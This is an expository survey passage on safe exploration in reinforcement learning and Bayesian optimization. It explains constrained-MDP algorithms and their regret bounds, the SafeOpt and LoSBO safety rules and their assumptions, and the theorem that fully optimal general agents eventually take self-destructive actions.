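Before each episode, the agent calculates a pessimistic cost for policies it might play. It raises the estimated cost of every action in every state by

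(1 + H·S)·√(Z/n),

where n is the number of times it has taken that action there and Z is a logarithmic factor. The increase is large enough to cover errors in the transition probabilities as well as in the costs. The agent then follows two rules:

- It plays the baseline until the baseline's own pessimistic cost falls below τ − d/2.
- After that, it permits every policy whose pessimistic cost is at most τ, and plays the one with the highest optimistic reward.

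With a limit of 0.01 and a baseline cost of 0.005, the agent repeats the baseline until its pessimistic estimate of the baseline's cost is below 0.0075. The remaining 0.0025 leaves room for the agent to start exploring with policies that differ slightly from the baseline. A linear program like Altman's finds the best permitted policy.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the agent plays meets the limit, and the regret is at most of order

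H³·√(S³·A·K)/d + H⁵·S³·A/min(d, d²),

up to logarithmic factors. The regret still grows like √K, but the agent pays for safety through d.

A short calculation shows where the 1/d comes from. Suppose the best safe policy fails the test because its pessimistic cost is τ + e. The agent could still mix it with the baseline. If it runs the best policy with probability p and the baseline otherwise, the pessimistic cost is p(τ + e) + (1 − p)(τ − d), ignoring any uncertainty about the baseline. This is within the limit if

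p ≤ d/(d + e).

The agent therefore does not use the best policy in a fraction e/(d + e) of episodes, which is at most e/d. Since e shrinks roughly like 1/√k by episode k, the total loss over K episodes is about √K/d.

The second term of the bound comes from the opening phase, in which the agent only repeats the baseline. Liu and colleagues prove that this phase lasts at most about H⁴·S³·A/min(d, d²) episodes. For a problem with 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and a margin of 1, this limit is 40 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The theorem therefore proves that safe learning is possible in this setting but gives little indication of how long it takes in practice.

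The baseline has to be *strictly* safe because a policy exactly on the limit has d = 0. Its pessimistic cost can never fall below its true cost, τ, so the agent would repeat it forever. The agent also has to know the baseline in advance because, in the first episode, it has no data to show that any other policy is safe. Stradi and colleagues argue that designers often have a "do-nothing" policy that breaks no constraint. A delivery robot has one, since it can stay parked, but an aircraft in flight does not.

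In *DOPE*, Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) implemented OptPess-LP and found it so pessimistic that it kept returning to the baseline for long stretches. Their own algorithm, DOPE, keeps the pessimistic test but also assumes the most favourable transition probabilities when searching for reward. This makes it explore more and lowers the regret bound by a factor of √S, and it gave much better results in simulations.

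An agent cannot keep a record for every state when there are too many states. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs with Linear Function Approximation* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for one by assuming that rewards, costs and transitions are linear in known features, and achieves zero violation and √K regret over K episodes. Its agent plays the safe policy only while it is unsure of that policy's safety, and the number of such episodes grows only logarithmically with K.

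### The price of a small margin

A designer's baseline policy may meet the constraint by a far smaller margin than the environment allows. For example, a robot might start with a policy that just meets its collision limit, although driving more slowly would meet it easily. The small margin holds OptPess-LP back in every later episode, because the algorithm keeps using the same starting point when it compares new policies with the limit.

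Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, distinguish the baseline's known margin, d, from the largest margin that any policy attains, ρ, which the agent does not know. Their algorithm, MA-OPS, first looks for a policy with a large margin and only then tries to earn reward.

It builds on S-OPS, an earlier algorithm by Stradi and colleagues for problems in which rewards can change arbitrarily between episodes. S-OPS picks a new policy optimistically, so that policy may be unsafe. It then calculates the new policy's pessimistic cost, τ + e. With probability d/(d + e), the agent follows the new policy for the whole episode, and otherwise it follows the baseline. If the pessimistic cost is within the limit, the agent always follows the new policy.

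MA-OPS uses the same coin toss in its search:

1. From the data so far, it calculates the largest margin that any policy could possibly have, and picks a policy that might attain it.
2. It calculates a pessimistic margin for that policy.
3. If either the original baseline or the new policy is certain to have at least half the largest possible margin, the search ends and that policy becomes the baseline.
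4. Otherwise the agent mixes the new policy with the original baseline, as in S-OPS, until it has run the new policy once. It then updates its estimates and returns to the first step.

The new baseline has a margin of at least ρ/2, and the agent runs S-OPS with it from then on. The search takes about 1/(dρ) episodes, but the agent tests policies in only about 1/ρ² episodes. The ratio is ρ/d, so an agent that starts with a twentieth of the attainable margin tests a policy in about one of every 20 search episodes.

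The total regret is of order √K/ρ + 1/(dρ), leaving out the factors for states, actions and episode length. The following values also leave out these factors and assume a million episodes and ρ = 0.2.

| Algorithm | Regret bound for d ≤ 1 | d = 0.01 | d = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | √K/d + 1/d² | 110,000 | 240,000 |
| S-OPS, as Zuo and Stradi analyse it | √K/d | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| MA-OPS | √K/ρ + 1/(dρ) | 5,500 | 6,000 |

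Halving d doubles the regret bound of S-OPS and slightly more than doubles that of OptPess-LP. For MA-OPS, it doubles the regret from the search, from 500 to 1,000, but leaves the part that grows with K unchanged. MA-OPS loses this advantage if the baseline already has nearly the largest margin. If d and ρ are equal and both halve, the regret from the search quadruples and the rest doubles.

Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm with the same safety guarantee can do better in the worst case, apart from constants and logarithms. One part of the proof resembles the Heaven or Hell problem. Two actions earn a high reward. One is safe with a margin of ρ and the other is unsafe, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Since it must be safe in both cases, it can give the two actions a total probability of only about d/ρ per episode. A single trial provides information of order ρ², so an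 episode provides about (d/ρ)·ρ² = dρ. The agent therefore needs about 1/(dρ) episodes to tell the actions apart, and it loses reward in each of those episodes by relying on the baseline.

The other part concerns an action whose cost is either exactly at the limit or about 1/√K above it. K episodes are too few to distinguish the two cases reliably. To be safe in the second case, the agent has to replace the action in about a 1/(ρ√K) fraction of episodes. In the first case, these replacements are unnecessary and add about √K/ρ to the regret.

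Unlike Hutter's agent, this one can escape its dilemma, because the limit lets it try the unsafe action with a small probability. The proof measures how much of the permitted risk the agent must take to gain information.

### What zero violation permits

The limit in all these theorems applies to an expected cost, and the coin toss is part of the expectation. Suppose that the limit is 0.01, the baseline has an expected cost of 0.005, and the worst possible episode has a cost of 1, which stands for a catastrophe. The agent has no data about a new policy, so it has to assume that the policy costs 1. If it runs the new policy with probability p, the expected cost is at most

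p·1 + (1 − p)·0.005.

This is within the limit if 0.995·p ≤ 0.005, so p can be as high as 0.005/0.995 = 1/199. S-OPS therefore runs the unverified policy in about 1 episode in 200, even if that policy is certain to be catastrophic. The unverified policy picks actions at random in the first episode.

Even if the new policy is always catastrophic, the expected cost is exactly 0.01, about half of it from the baseline's own risk, so the rule still meets its constraint. OptPess-LP has no separate coin toss, but it also tests expected cost, so a policy can pass by taking an untried action with a small enough probability.

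A safer baseline increases the risk from new policies. If the baseline never causes harm, the margin is the full 0.01, and the agent may run an unverified policy in 1 episode in 100. This margin permits exploration much as a conservative bandit's accumulated reward does, except that the agent accepts a chance of harm in the current episode rather than a loss that earlier reward already covers.

The robot that alternated between the stairs and the lift violated its limit on half its trips. If it tossed a fair coin before each trip, every trip would have an expected cost of 0.01 and none would count as a violation. The expected number of falls is the same in both cases. Requiring the limit in every episode prevents good episodes from offsetting bad ones, but each episode's expected cost still averages over the outcomes of the coin toss. Stradi and colleagues' remark about the crash also applies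 here, because a patient who receives the fatal treatment gains nothing from the 198 others who do not.

Someone who sets a limit of 0.01 has arguably accepted this risk, and the algorithm only uses what the limit allows. That is a fair defence when the limit applies to energy use or motor wear. When it applies to the risk of a catastrophe, repeating that risk soon makes a catastrophe nearly certain, as it did for the robot on the stairs, so the designer would have to set a much lower limit.

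A lower limit keeps the agent safe but makes learning extremely slow. For example, a limit of one in a million per episode keeps the total risk over 10,000 episodes to about 1 percent. Costs are never negative, so no policy's margin can exceed the limit, and both d and ρ are at most one in a million. The agent can then run an unverified policy in at most about one episode in a million, so it has at most about a 1 percent chance of running one at all in 10,000 episodes. Repeating the baseline gives it no evidence about actions the baseline never takes, because it keeps a separate record for every state and action.

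### When no safe policy is known

Without a known safe baseline policy, some violation is unavoidable at the start. Liu and colleagues have a second algorithm for this case, OptPess-PrimalDual, which needs to know only that a strictly safe policy exists and how far below the limit it stays. The algorithm tightens the limit at first and relaxes it gradually. Its total violation stays below a constant however long it runs, but this total is a signed sum, so later episodes under the limit can offset earlier violations.

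Two later results count only the amounts by which episodes exceed the limit. CV-OPS, by Stradi and colleagues, uses a fixed number of episodes to find a strictly safe policy and then runs S-OPS. Its violation is of order 1/ρ⁴, which, leaving out other factors, is 625 for ρ = 0.2 and 100 million for ρ = 0.01. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) describes another method that tightens the limit at first. The excesses total at most a logarithmic factor in K, but the regret grows like K^(5/6), which is 100,000 over a million episodes, compared with 1,000 for √K.

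Even a constant total offers no protection against a fatal error, because the agent is most likely to make its errors at the beginning.

Sometimes only the finished policy has to be safe, for example when the agent trains in a simulator. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, calculate how many episodes of learning this takes. They distinguish two goals for the policy that the agent finally returns. In both cases, its expected reward must be within ε of the best safe policy's. Under *relaxed feasibility*, its expected cost may also exceed the limit by up to ε, whereas under *strict feasibility* it may not exceed the limit at all. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of episodes is

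S·A·H³/ε² for relaxed feasibility and S·A·H⁵/(ε²·ρ²) for strict feasibility,

where ρ is again the largest margin that any policy attains.

The first number is the same as for an MDP with no safety constraint, so a constraint with a small tolerance does not increase the data needed. The second, which allows no violation, is larger by a factor of H²/ρ². With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, ε = 0.5 and ρ = 1, the two numbers are 160,000 and 16 million. If the largest margin, ρ, is only 0.5, the second rises to 64 million, while the first does not change.

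The algorithm reaches strict feasibility by planning for a limit slightly below the real one, so that errors in its estimates don't push the final policy over the real limit. "Zero violation" here describes only that final policy. Liu, Li and Yang add up violations during learning with their signs, so episodes under the limit can cancel out episodes over it. The theorem would therefore not guarantee that the agent stays within the limit for a patient it treats during learning.

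### Limits imposed at every step

A limit at every step rules out the coin toss if the designers treat the catastrophe as an unsafe state. Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, call an action unsafe if it has any chance of leading to a violation, and a state unsafe if every action available there is unsafe. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the episode, as a shield does, and permits an action only if all its possible next states are safe. This rule forbids a policy that causes a catastrophe in one episode in a hundred, even if its expected cost is only 0.01.

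For this stricter guarantee, the agent must start with a known safe subgraph, which is a set of states, actions and next states that it can follow to the end of every episode without breaking a limit. It must also know which next states each action can lead to, though not how probable they are. Shi and colleagues argue that without knowing the possible next states, no safe learner can have regret that grows more slowly than K. An agent that wrongly believes a good action might lead to a staircase never takes that action and keeps losing reward, while an agent that overlooks a real staircase eventually falls.

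The agent also needs a way to judge actions it has not taken. Shi and colleagues assume that safety values and transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features, so the agent can use evidence from safe actions to judge others, as in safe linear bandits. The regret grows like √K divided by a safety margin, so here too a smaller margin means more regret. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (2023) describes an alternative in which the agent knows one safe action in every state. This works only if the agent can never reach a state in which every action is dangerous.

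Limits at every step can be too strict for costs that build up gradually. Kitamura and colleagues give the example of a drone, which can use a lot of energy for a moment without harm as long as its battery doesn't run out. A limit on the whole episode suits the battery better, though a limit at every step still suits the drone's distance from a wall.

Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, study an agent that has a limit at every step but no known safe policy. Staying below the limit at one step does not offset exceeding it at another. The agent gradually rules out actions that exceed the limit or lead to states with no safe continuation. It breaks the limit while it learns, with a total violation of order H·√(S·A·K). If every unsafe action exceeds the limit by at least some fixed amount, the agent can identify such actions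 sooner, and the total grows only as a power of log K. Even then, it has to take some unsafe actions to find out that they are unsafe.

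## How large a safe step is, and what happens when SafeOpt's assumptions fail, 2021 to 2025

SafeOpt's guarantee holds only if someone supplies three correct numbers before learning starts: a Lipschitz constant L, a bound on the noise and a bound B on the RKHS norm. The confidence width follows from B and the noise bound, but Fiedler and colleagues found that earlier implementations all replaced it with a shortcut, usually a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. They also tested how this shortcut affects safety.

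### What a wrong width does

They first checked the intervals without an optimizer. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10, simulated 10,000 sets of 100 noisy measurements for each function, and fitted a GP with the correct kernel to every set. With a width of 2, part of the function lay outside its interval in an average of 27 percent of cases. The standard deviation between functions was 39 percentage points, so a designer who tried the shortcut on a few easy functions might never see it fail.

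A faulty interval does harm only if the optimizer relies on it, so Fiedler and colleagues then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function, again with a norm of 10. They set the safety threshold slightly below the function's average value, which made a large part of the range unsafe. Each run started at a random safe input and used a Lipschitz constant 10 percent above the steepest slope. With a constant width of 2, 2,862 runs tested at least one unsafe input. With the theoretical width, computed from the true norm and δ = 0.01, no run did. When they entered a norm of 2.5 in the same formula, 1,338 runs tested an unsafe input, although δ = 0.01 should allow only about 100.

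This function appears to be the worst of 100 that they tested in the same way, and the average result is milder.

| Width of the intervals | Runs that never started exploring | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Theoretical, norm set to 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Theoretical, true norm of 10 | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
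| Theoretical, norm set to 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |

Performance here is how far the best input found lies above the threshold, as a percentage of the greatest possible distance.

With the understated norm, the average failure rate stayed just below 1 percent. But the theorem guarantees at most 1 percent for *every* function that meets its assumptions, and a clinic can't choose which function its patient has. The table also helps explain why researchers use the shortcut, since valid intervals kept almost a third of runs from starting and lowered performance. If an unsafe test only wastes an afternoon, a 4 percent failure rate may be acceptable. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that SafeOpt, as people use it in practice, is cautious but doesn't enforce a hard limit.

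A wrong length scale, like a wrong norm, can lead to unsafe tests. In another experiment, they kept the norm at 10 but gave the GP a length scale four times too long, which amounts to assuming that the function varies much more slowly than it does. They report unsafe tests in 12.57 percent of all runs, but in only 9.43 percent of runs on the worst function. One of these figures must be a mistake, because an average cannot exceed the worst case, but both are around ten times the permitted rate.

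### Why the norm is hard to bound

Safety depends on B, the bound on the function's RKHS norm, but B is hard to work out. The many formulas for the norm all require detailed knowledge of the whole function, which the optimizer lacks. An engineer may know a motor's top speed, or a doctor the usual range of a drug's effect, but Fiedler and colleagues know of no realistic case in which anyone has turned such knowledge into a numerical bound on the norm.

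The norm also depends on the kernel. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, give the norm of the sine wave sin(2πx) under three kernels from the same family. It is 4.5 under the kernel that allows the roughest functions, 21 under the next and 65 under the smoothest. A designer who changes the kernel therefore has to find a new bound, even if the system stays the same.

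Measurements alone don't solve the problem because, as Wenzel and colleagues point out, a finite number of them can in general only underestimate the norm. A computer can calculate the norm of the least complex curve through a set of exact measurements, but this norm is never larger than the true one. Suppose a clinic finds a comfort of 8 at 1, 2 and 3 milliamps. A nearly flat curve fits these results and has a small norm. If comfort collapses at 4 milliamps, the true norm is much larger, but the three measurements contain no sign of it.

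A very large B is safe, but it can stop exploration, because the confidence interval extends at least B times the uncertainty σ on each side. In the tests above, the GP assumed a noise variance of 0.01, so a first measurement leaves a σ of about 0.1 at the tested input. The interval then extends at least 1 unit on each side with B = 10, and at least 2 units with B = 20. If the true value is only 1.5 units above the threshold, the wider interval leaves no guaranteed margin from which to take a step. Repeating the test shrinks the interval slowly, since halving it takes about four times as many measurements. It is also hard to tell which B is cautious, because few people have any intuition for whether a norm of 20 is large.

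Recent work still has this difficulty. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) lists the norm bound, the kernel and the GP's other settings among the things safety depends on. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes a known bound on the norm of the error in a robot's model, on the grounds that nobody can certify a policy without some prior knowledge. The Heaven or Hell problem shows that some prior knowledge is necessary, but it doesn't have to be a bound on a norm.

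### LoSBO: a rule with only a slope and a noise bound

Fiedler and colleagues propose an alternative, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization (LoSBO). Its safety rule uses only the Lipschitz constant L and a bound E on the size of the noise.

Suppose that a test at input x gives the reading y. The noise can have raised the reading by at most E, so the true value f(x) is at least y − E. At a distance r from x, the value can be lower than f(x) by at most L·r. It is therefore at least

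y − E − L·r,

and this is at or above the threshold h whenever

r ≤ (y − E − h)/L.

LoSBO adds every input within this distance to the safe set. The first inputs are safe and the rule adds only safe ones, so every test is guaranteed to be safe. LoSBO still uses the GP to choose which safe input to test next, but the GP's errors can only make the search less efficient. A designer can adjust the width of the GP's confidence bounds during the search without affecting safety.

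In the comfort example, the threshold is 5 and L is 1.5 points per milliamp. Suppose a patient's rating is never more than 0.5 points off. A rating of 8.2 is then enough to certify every setting within (8.2 − 0.5 − 5)/1.5 = 1.8 milliamps of the one rated.

The noise can also make a reading too low. In the worst case y is f(x) − E, and the certified distance shrinks to

(f(x) − h − 2E)/L.

A single test is therefore guaranteed to certify a new setting only if the margin, f(x) − h, is greater than 2E. The reading may be too low by up to E, and the rule always subtracts another E in case the reading was too high. If the true comfort is 5.8, the margin is 0.8 and the rating may be anywhere from 5.3 to 6.3, but a rating of 5.5 or less certifies no new settings. If the stimulator has fixed settings, the margin also has to cover the possible fall in comfort between one setting and the next.

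LoSBO keeps everything that any reading has certified, so repeating a test can extend the certified distance if just one new reading is higher than the earlier ones. If readings sometimes come close to the upper end of their range, the certified distance approaches (f(x) − h)/L, as if there were no noise. This is still safe, because no reading minus E can exceed the true value.

Near the edge of the safe set, a safe setting can produce a reading below the threshold and set off an unnecessary emergency stop. Fiedler and colleagues suggest using 2E in place of E when such a stop would be a serious problem. Certified settings then never produce a reading below the threshold, but a test is guaranteed to certify a new setting only if the margin is greater than 3E.

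In the test with 100 functions, LoSBO made no unsafe choices and failed to start in only 0.018 percent of runs. Its final performance was 90.9 percent, better than SafeOpt's even when SafeOpt was given the true norm. This is probably because LoSBO could use narrow, optimistic intervals to choose its tests without relying on them for safety. Fiedler and colleagues also tried a variant with up to ten parameters. It searches the certified regions directly instead of comparing points on a grid, which makes it practical for problems with more parameters.

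It is unsurprising that no tests were unsafe, because Fiedler and colleagues had calculated L from the function itself and supplied a correct noise bound. The experiments are more informative about how well LoSBO explores, which no theorem guarantees. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it could explore badly on some unusual functions, although they saw no such case.

In a real application, practitioners still have to find L. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving it from physics or detailed simulations, and say that practitioners have to judge the assumption case by case. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* calls finding such a bound "not trivial". LoSBO's advantage is that the assumption has a clear meaning. A doctor can at least consider whether one more milliamp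 could reduce comfort by more than 1.5 points, but has no way to judge an RKHS norm.

### What a wrong slope costs

The effects of a wrong L are easiest to see without noise. Suppose the threshold is 0, the value at the starting point is 1, and the value falls by 1 per unit of distance towards the danger.

A learner that uses L = 2 takes a first step of 1/2, which reduces the value to 0.5. Its next two steps are 0.25 and 0.125. The margin halves with each step, so it falls below 0.01 after seven steps. With L = 20, the first step is 0.05 and each step removes 5 percent of the remaining margin, so the learner needs 90 steps to get below 0.01. In general, if the true slope is s, each step multiplies the margin by 1 − s/L.

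If the learner uses L = 2 but the true slope is 4, the first step is still 0.5, and the value falls by 2, from 1 to −1. Setting L to half the true slope thus causes a failure on the first step, while using L = 20 instead of L = 2 when the true slope is 1 adds 83 steps. When failure is final, the designer has good reason to choose a large L and accept slow progress.

Noise may permanently keep the learner some distance from the safety limit. With an assumed maximum slope of L = 2, a true slope of 1, noise of up to E = 0.1 and the worst possible readings, the margin falls from 1 to 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.25 over four steps. It keeps approaching 2E = 0.2 but never reaches it.

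A cliff is worse because no finite L is large enough, and the rule therefore cannot certify any positive step. Suppose the value stays at 1 for the first 0.3 units and then drops to −10 over no distance. A learner that uses L = 2 takes a step of 0.5 and goes over the edge. If the drop is instead spread over 0.001 units, L = 11,000 is valid, but the learner needs about 3,300 steps to cross the flat ground before it.

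Engineers do encounter functions that are nearly this steep. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system whose distance from its target is multiplied by a number *a* at every step. If the system starts at a distance of 1, its distance after 100,000 steps is about 0.00005 when *a* is 0.9999 and about 22,000 when *a* is 1.0001. A change in a controller setting that shifts *a* by 0.0002 can therefore make a stable system unstable.

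LoSBO's proof also works with limits other than a constant slope, as long as the largest possible fall shrinks to zero as the distance does. For example, if the value can fall by at most 3√r over a distance r, a margin of 1 makes steps of up to (1/3)², or about 0.11, safe. No such limit holds at a cliff, because the fall there does not shrink to zero as the step gets shorter.

Measuring the slope during the search does not solve this either. On the flat ground before the cliff, the estimated slope is zero, so a step of any length would seem safe. Fiedler and colleagues reject methods that estimate L from tests when the safety limit must never be crossed, because those tests would already have to be safe.

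### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak and colleagues want to keep the RKHS norm but stop guessing it. They regard a Lipschitz constant as about as hard to find as a norm, so replacing one with the other does not seem to them to solve the problem. Their algorithm is a version of SafeOpt that calculates a new B before every test, in three steps:

1. It generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far, allowing for noise. Over the full range, each is a sum of 500 curves shaped like the kernel. The measurements fix the heights of the first few curves, and the rest have random positions and heights.
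2. It calculates the norm of each random function, which is easy because the computer knows the function completely.
3. It sorts the norms, discards some of the largest and takes the largest remaining one as B.

The algorithm also calculates the function's norm over small regions around each tested input. The function is probably roughest where it is unsafe, so its norm over a small safe region can be much lower than its norm over the whole range. A lower norm permits larger steps.

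The guarantee mainly assumes that the norm of the true function behaves like one more random draw from the same distribution as the other 1,000. The chance that it is larger than all of them is then 1 in 1,001. The experiments required B to be large enough with probability 90 percent, which with 1,000 draws lets the algorithm discard nearly 80 of the largest norms. Together with the usual 1 percent risk from noise, this makes a whole run safe with probability at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89 percent. That figure holds with 99 percent confidence, because an unlucky set of random functions could make B too small. A risk of up to 11 percent that a run is unsafe is far more than a clinic would accept, though stricter settings are possible.

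In a test on 200 artificial functions, the method underestimated the norm only twice. On a function with a norm of 5, it stayed safe and found the best input. SafeOpt made unsafe choices when its norm was set to 1, and when its norm was set to 25, it was too cautious to find the best input in the available time.

Tokmak and colleagues then used six simulated machines, including a lunar lander and an eight-jointed walking robot. They trained a controller for each machine, changed the conditions (for example, by adding wind), and let the optimizer learn a correction. Their method improved all six controllers without an unsafe test. SafeOpt with a small norm often failed, for instance by crashing the lander, and with a large norm it mostly made little progress or stopped early. On a real Furuta pendulum, their method improved the controller considerably over 30 tests, all of them safe.

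These results show that a norm estimated from data can work much better than a bad guess, but the objection remains that the data must come from tests that are already safe. Before its first step, the algorithm has measured only the starting point, so the 1,000 random functions depend almost entirely on how the designer chose to generate them. Later measurements come only from inputs certified as safe and may reveal little about how rough the function is elsewhere. The proof also uses the smallest estimate so far, so later signs of a rougher function cannot raise the bound.

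Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption amounts to being able to sample functions from the distribution that the real one comes from. They argue that fixing B also assumes something about which functions can occur, and that their assumption allows for a wide range of norms and improves with data. This argument is fair if the alternative is to guess B. It is most convincing when the designer has experience with many similar systems, such as earlier pendulums of the same type, which shows what the random functions should look like. It is less convincing when a new treatment is given to its first patient.

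Wenzel and colleagues estimate the norm on a firmer theoretical basis, but from a different kind of data. They measure a function on finer and finer grids, calculate the norm of the simplest curve through each grid's measurements, and use the rate at which these norms level off to predict the final value. Where the true norm could be calculated, their estimates were within 1 percent of it. One estimated upper bound was too low, by less than 0.01 percent.

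However, the method needs exact measurements across the whole range of inputs, at as many as 513 points for a function of one variable, and every measurement must be safe to take. One example meets these requirements because the function is a controller for a chemical reactor, and a computer can calculate its output for any state without using the reactor. To use the method on a patient, a clinic would first have to test settings across the whole range, including the harmful ones.

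### Allowing for cliffs

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) also avoids the norm, by using random functions directly, and needs no Lipschitz constant. The designer supplies a way to generate whole functions, which may contain sudden jumps. The algorithm generates functions that fit the data, often several hundred, and certifies an input only if all of them are above the threshold there.

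A designer who expects cliffs can therefore include them in the generator without knowing where they are. But the designer still has to know what kinds of cliffs can occur and how common they are, because the method does not protect against a cliff that the generator would never produce.

The guarantee, like HdSafeBO's, applies to each test separately. In the experiments it was 90 percent, which would allow an average of two unsafe tests in 20. All 20 tests on a real Furuta pendulum were safe, so the actual risk was probably well below the permitted one. The tuned controller also kept the pole much steadier. But this experiment used a generator of continuous functions. Tokmak and colleagues showed that their intervals could contain a function with jumps, but did not use them to search safely near such a jump.

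### When the noise assumption fails

LoSBO assumes that the noise never exceeds a fixed size. SafeOpt's usual theory allows sub-Gaussian noise, in which large errors are at least as rare as under a normal distribution with standard deviation R. Both assumptions can fail, with consequences similar to those of a wrong slope.

Suppose an engineer uses LoSBO with normally distributed noise and sets E to three standard deviations. A single reading has a 0.135 percent chance of being too high by more than E, but over 100 tests the chance of at least one such reading is about 13 percent. Not every such reading leads to an unsafe test, but the hard guarantee no longer holds.

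Noise can also be larger for some inputs than for others, or produce extreme errors much more often than a normal distribution would. In *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025) mention radar and lidar sensors, network delays and controller tuning as cases where the usual assumption fails. Their method works for any noise that a computer can simulate. In each round, it draws random errors from the noise distribution and uses the largest as a bound on the real error. With one unknown function and the settings in their experiments, it needs 71 draws in the first round and 171 by round 200. It combines the bounds from all rounds to set the width of the confidence intervals.

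The designer therefore has to know the distribution of the noise, not just a limit on its size. The bound for any one round also has up to a 10 percent chance of being too small, so over a long run some errors may well exceed their bounds. But the width of the intervals depends on the combined size of all the errors, and one error above its bound is rarely enough to push the combined size above the combined bound. If the noise is very heavy, the intervals may widen so fast that the search is not guaranteed to finish.

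In a simulation with ordinary bounded noise, the new method performed about as well as the standard one. In a second simulation, the noise grew with the input and had heavier tails than a normal distribution. There, the standard method made unsafe choices, while the new one explored more slowly and stayed safe. But Tokmak and colleagues had set R to 0.00001 for the standard method, although the real noise had a standard deviation of up to about 0.2. The comparison therefore shows the danger of understating the noise by a factor of up to about 20,000, and shows little about how much harm heavier tails do by themselves.

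They also tuned two settings of a simulated robot arm over 200 tests without a violation, this time assuming normally distributed noise. The method still requires the RKHS norm. They had constructed the artificial functions in their other simulations to have a norm of 1, and they also used 1 for the robot arm, where the true norm is unknown.

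## Learners that cannot afford to try everything, 2019 to 2026

SafeOpt and LoSBO stay safe only if someone supplies a correct limit on how abruptly outcomes can change. Other theorists have studied agents that start with almost no such knowledge, in environments that may contain traps and never reset. To be sure of eventually acting as well as possible in any such environment, an agent must keep trying everything, including actions that could destroy it. The agents with better prospects either leave exploration to someone else or decline to act.

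### Why a fully optimal learner destroys itself

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) considers very general environments. At each step the agent picks an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The probabilities of each observation and reward can depend on the whole history in any computable way, so the agent may never see the same situation twice.

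The value of a policy is its average expected future reward, with later rewards counting less. A value of 1 means the highest possible reward forever. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its value approaches the best it could still achieve from its current position. Like the measure Hutter suggested in 2000, this standard does not count what the agent has already lost.

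The theorem also assumes that the agent's value in the true environment never gets arbitrarily close to 1, an assumption called No Heaven. The agent may sometimes receive the highest reward, but it can't reach a point after which it receives that reward almost all the time. Under this assumption, Cohen and colleagues prove that for any event, with probability 1, either the event happens or the agent loses access to it. Losing access means that, after some time, the agent no longer has recurring, recognizable opportunities to bring the event about with at least some fixed probability.

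The proof compares two worlds. Suppose that in the first, a robot passes a red button every morning, has pressed it 20 times with no benefit, and will never press it again. The second world is identical except that the 21st press brings the highest reward forever. This world is computable if the first one is, so the robot has to become optimal there too. But until it presses the button again, its experience is the same in both worlds, so it behaves the same in both. In the second world, it could therefore get a value of 1 by pressing the button on any morning, but it never does, and under the No Heaven assumption its own value stays some distance below 1. That contradicts the assumption that the robot is asymptotically optimal. It must therefore press the button a 21st time, and the same argument applies to the 22nd press and all later ones.

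Cohen and colleagues extend this argument to plans of any length. If the situation in which a plan could start keeps recurring, the agent carries out the plan infinitely often. If one such plan has at least a 0.1 percent chance of destroying the robot each time, endless repetition makes the robot's destruction certain.

The robot can escape this only if it no longer has any opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated and compare it to a patient in a mental hospital, where even a pen gives people the capacity to destroy themselves. Being unable to destroy itself doesn't limit a chess program, but a robot in the real world would have to lose most of its abilities to reach that state. Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave "destruction" undefined because the theorem holds for any event a reader chooses.

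It helps only a little to weaken the standard so that the agent has to approach the best value only on average over time. The agent can then ignore opportunities that become ever rarer, but it still eventually causes any event for which an opportunity keeps arising in a fixed share of its steps.

### Is the standard too demanding?

A natural objection is that nobody needs an agent that is optimal in every computable world. As a child, one of the three authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could not find out any other way. Most people would say he chose correctly and that a standard requiring him to jump is a bad one.

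Cohen and colleagues reply that their standard is much weaker than the usual goal of regret that grows more slowly than T. Low regret requires an agent to do as well as was possible from the start, whereas their agent only has to do as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. Their way of scoring the agent is weaker, but the agent must succeed in every computable environment, while regret bounds usually cover a narrow class, such as MDPs with a finite diameter. If the agent could rule out in advance the world where the 21st press leads to heaven, it could stop pressing.

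The objection is therefore a good reason to reject the standard, but it doesn't weaken the theorem. Cohen and colleagues similarly conclude that safe exploration researchers need different goals. The theorem also has no time limit, so it is compatible with an agent that survives for a billion years.

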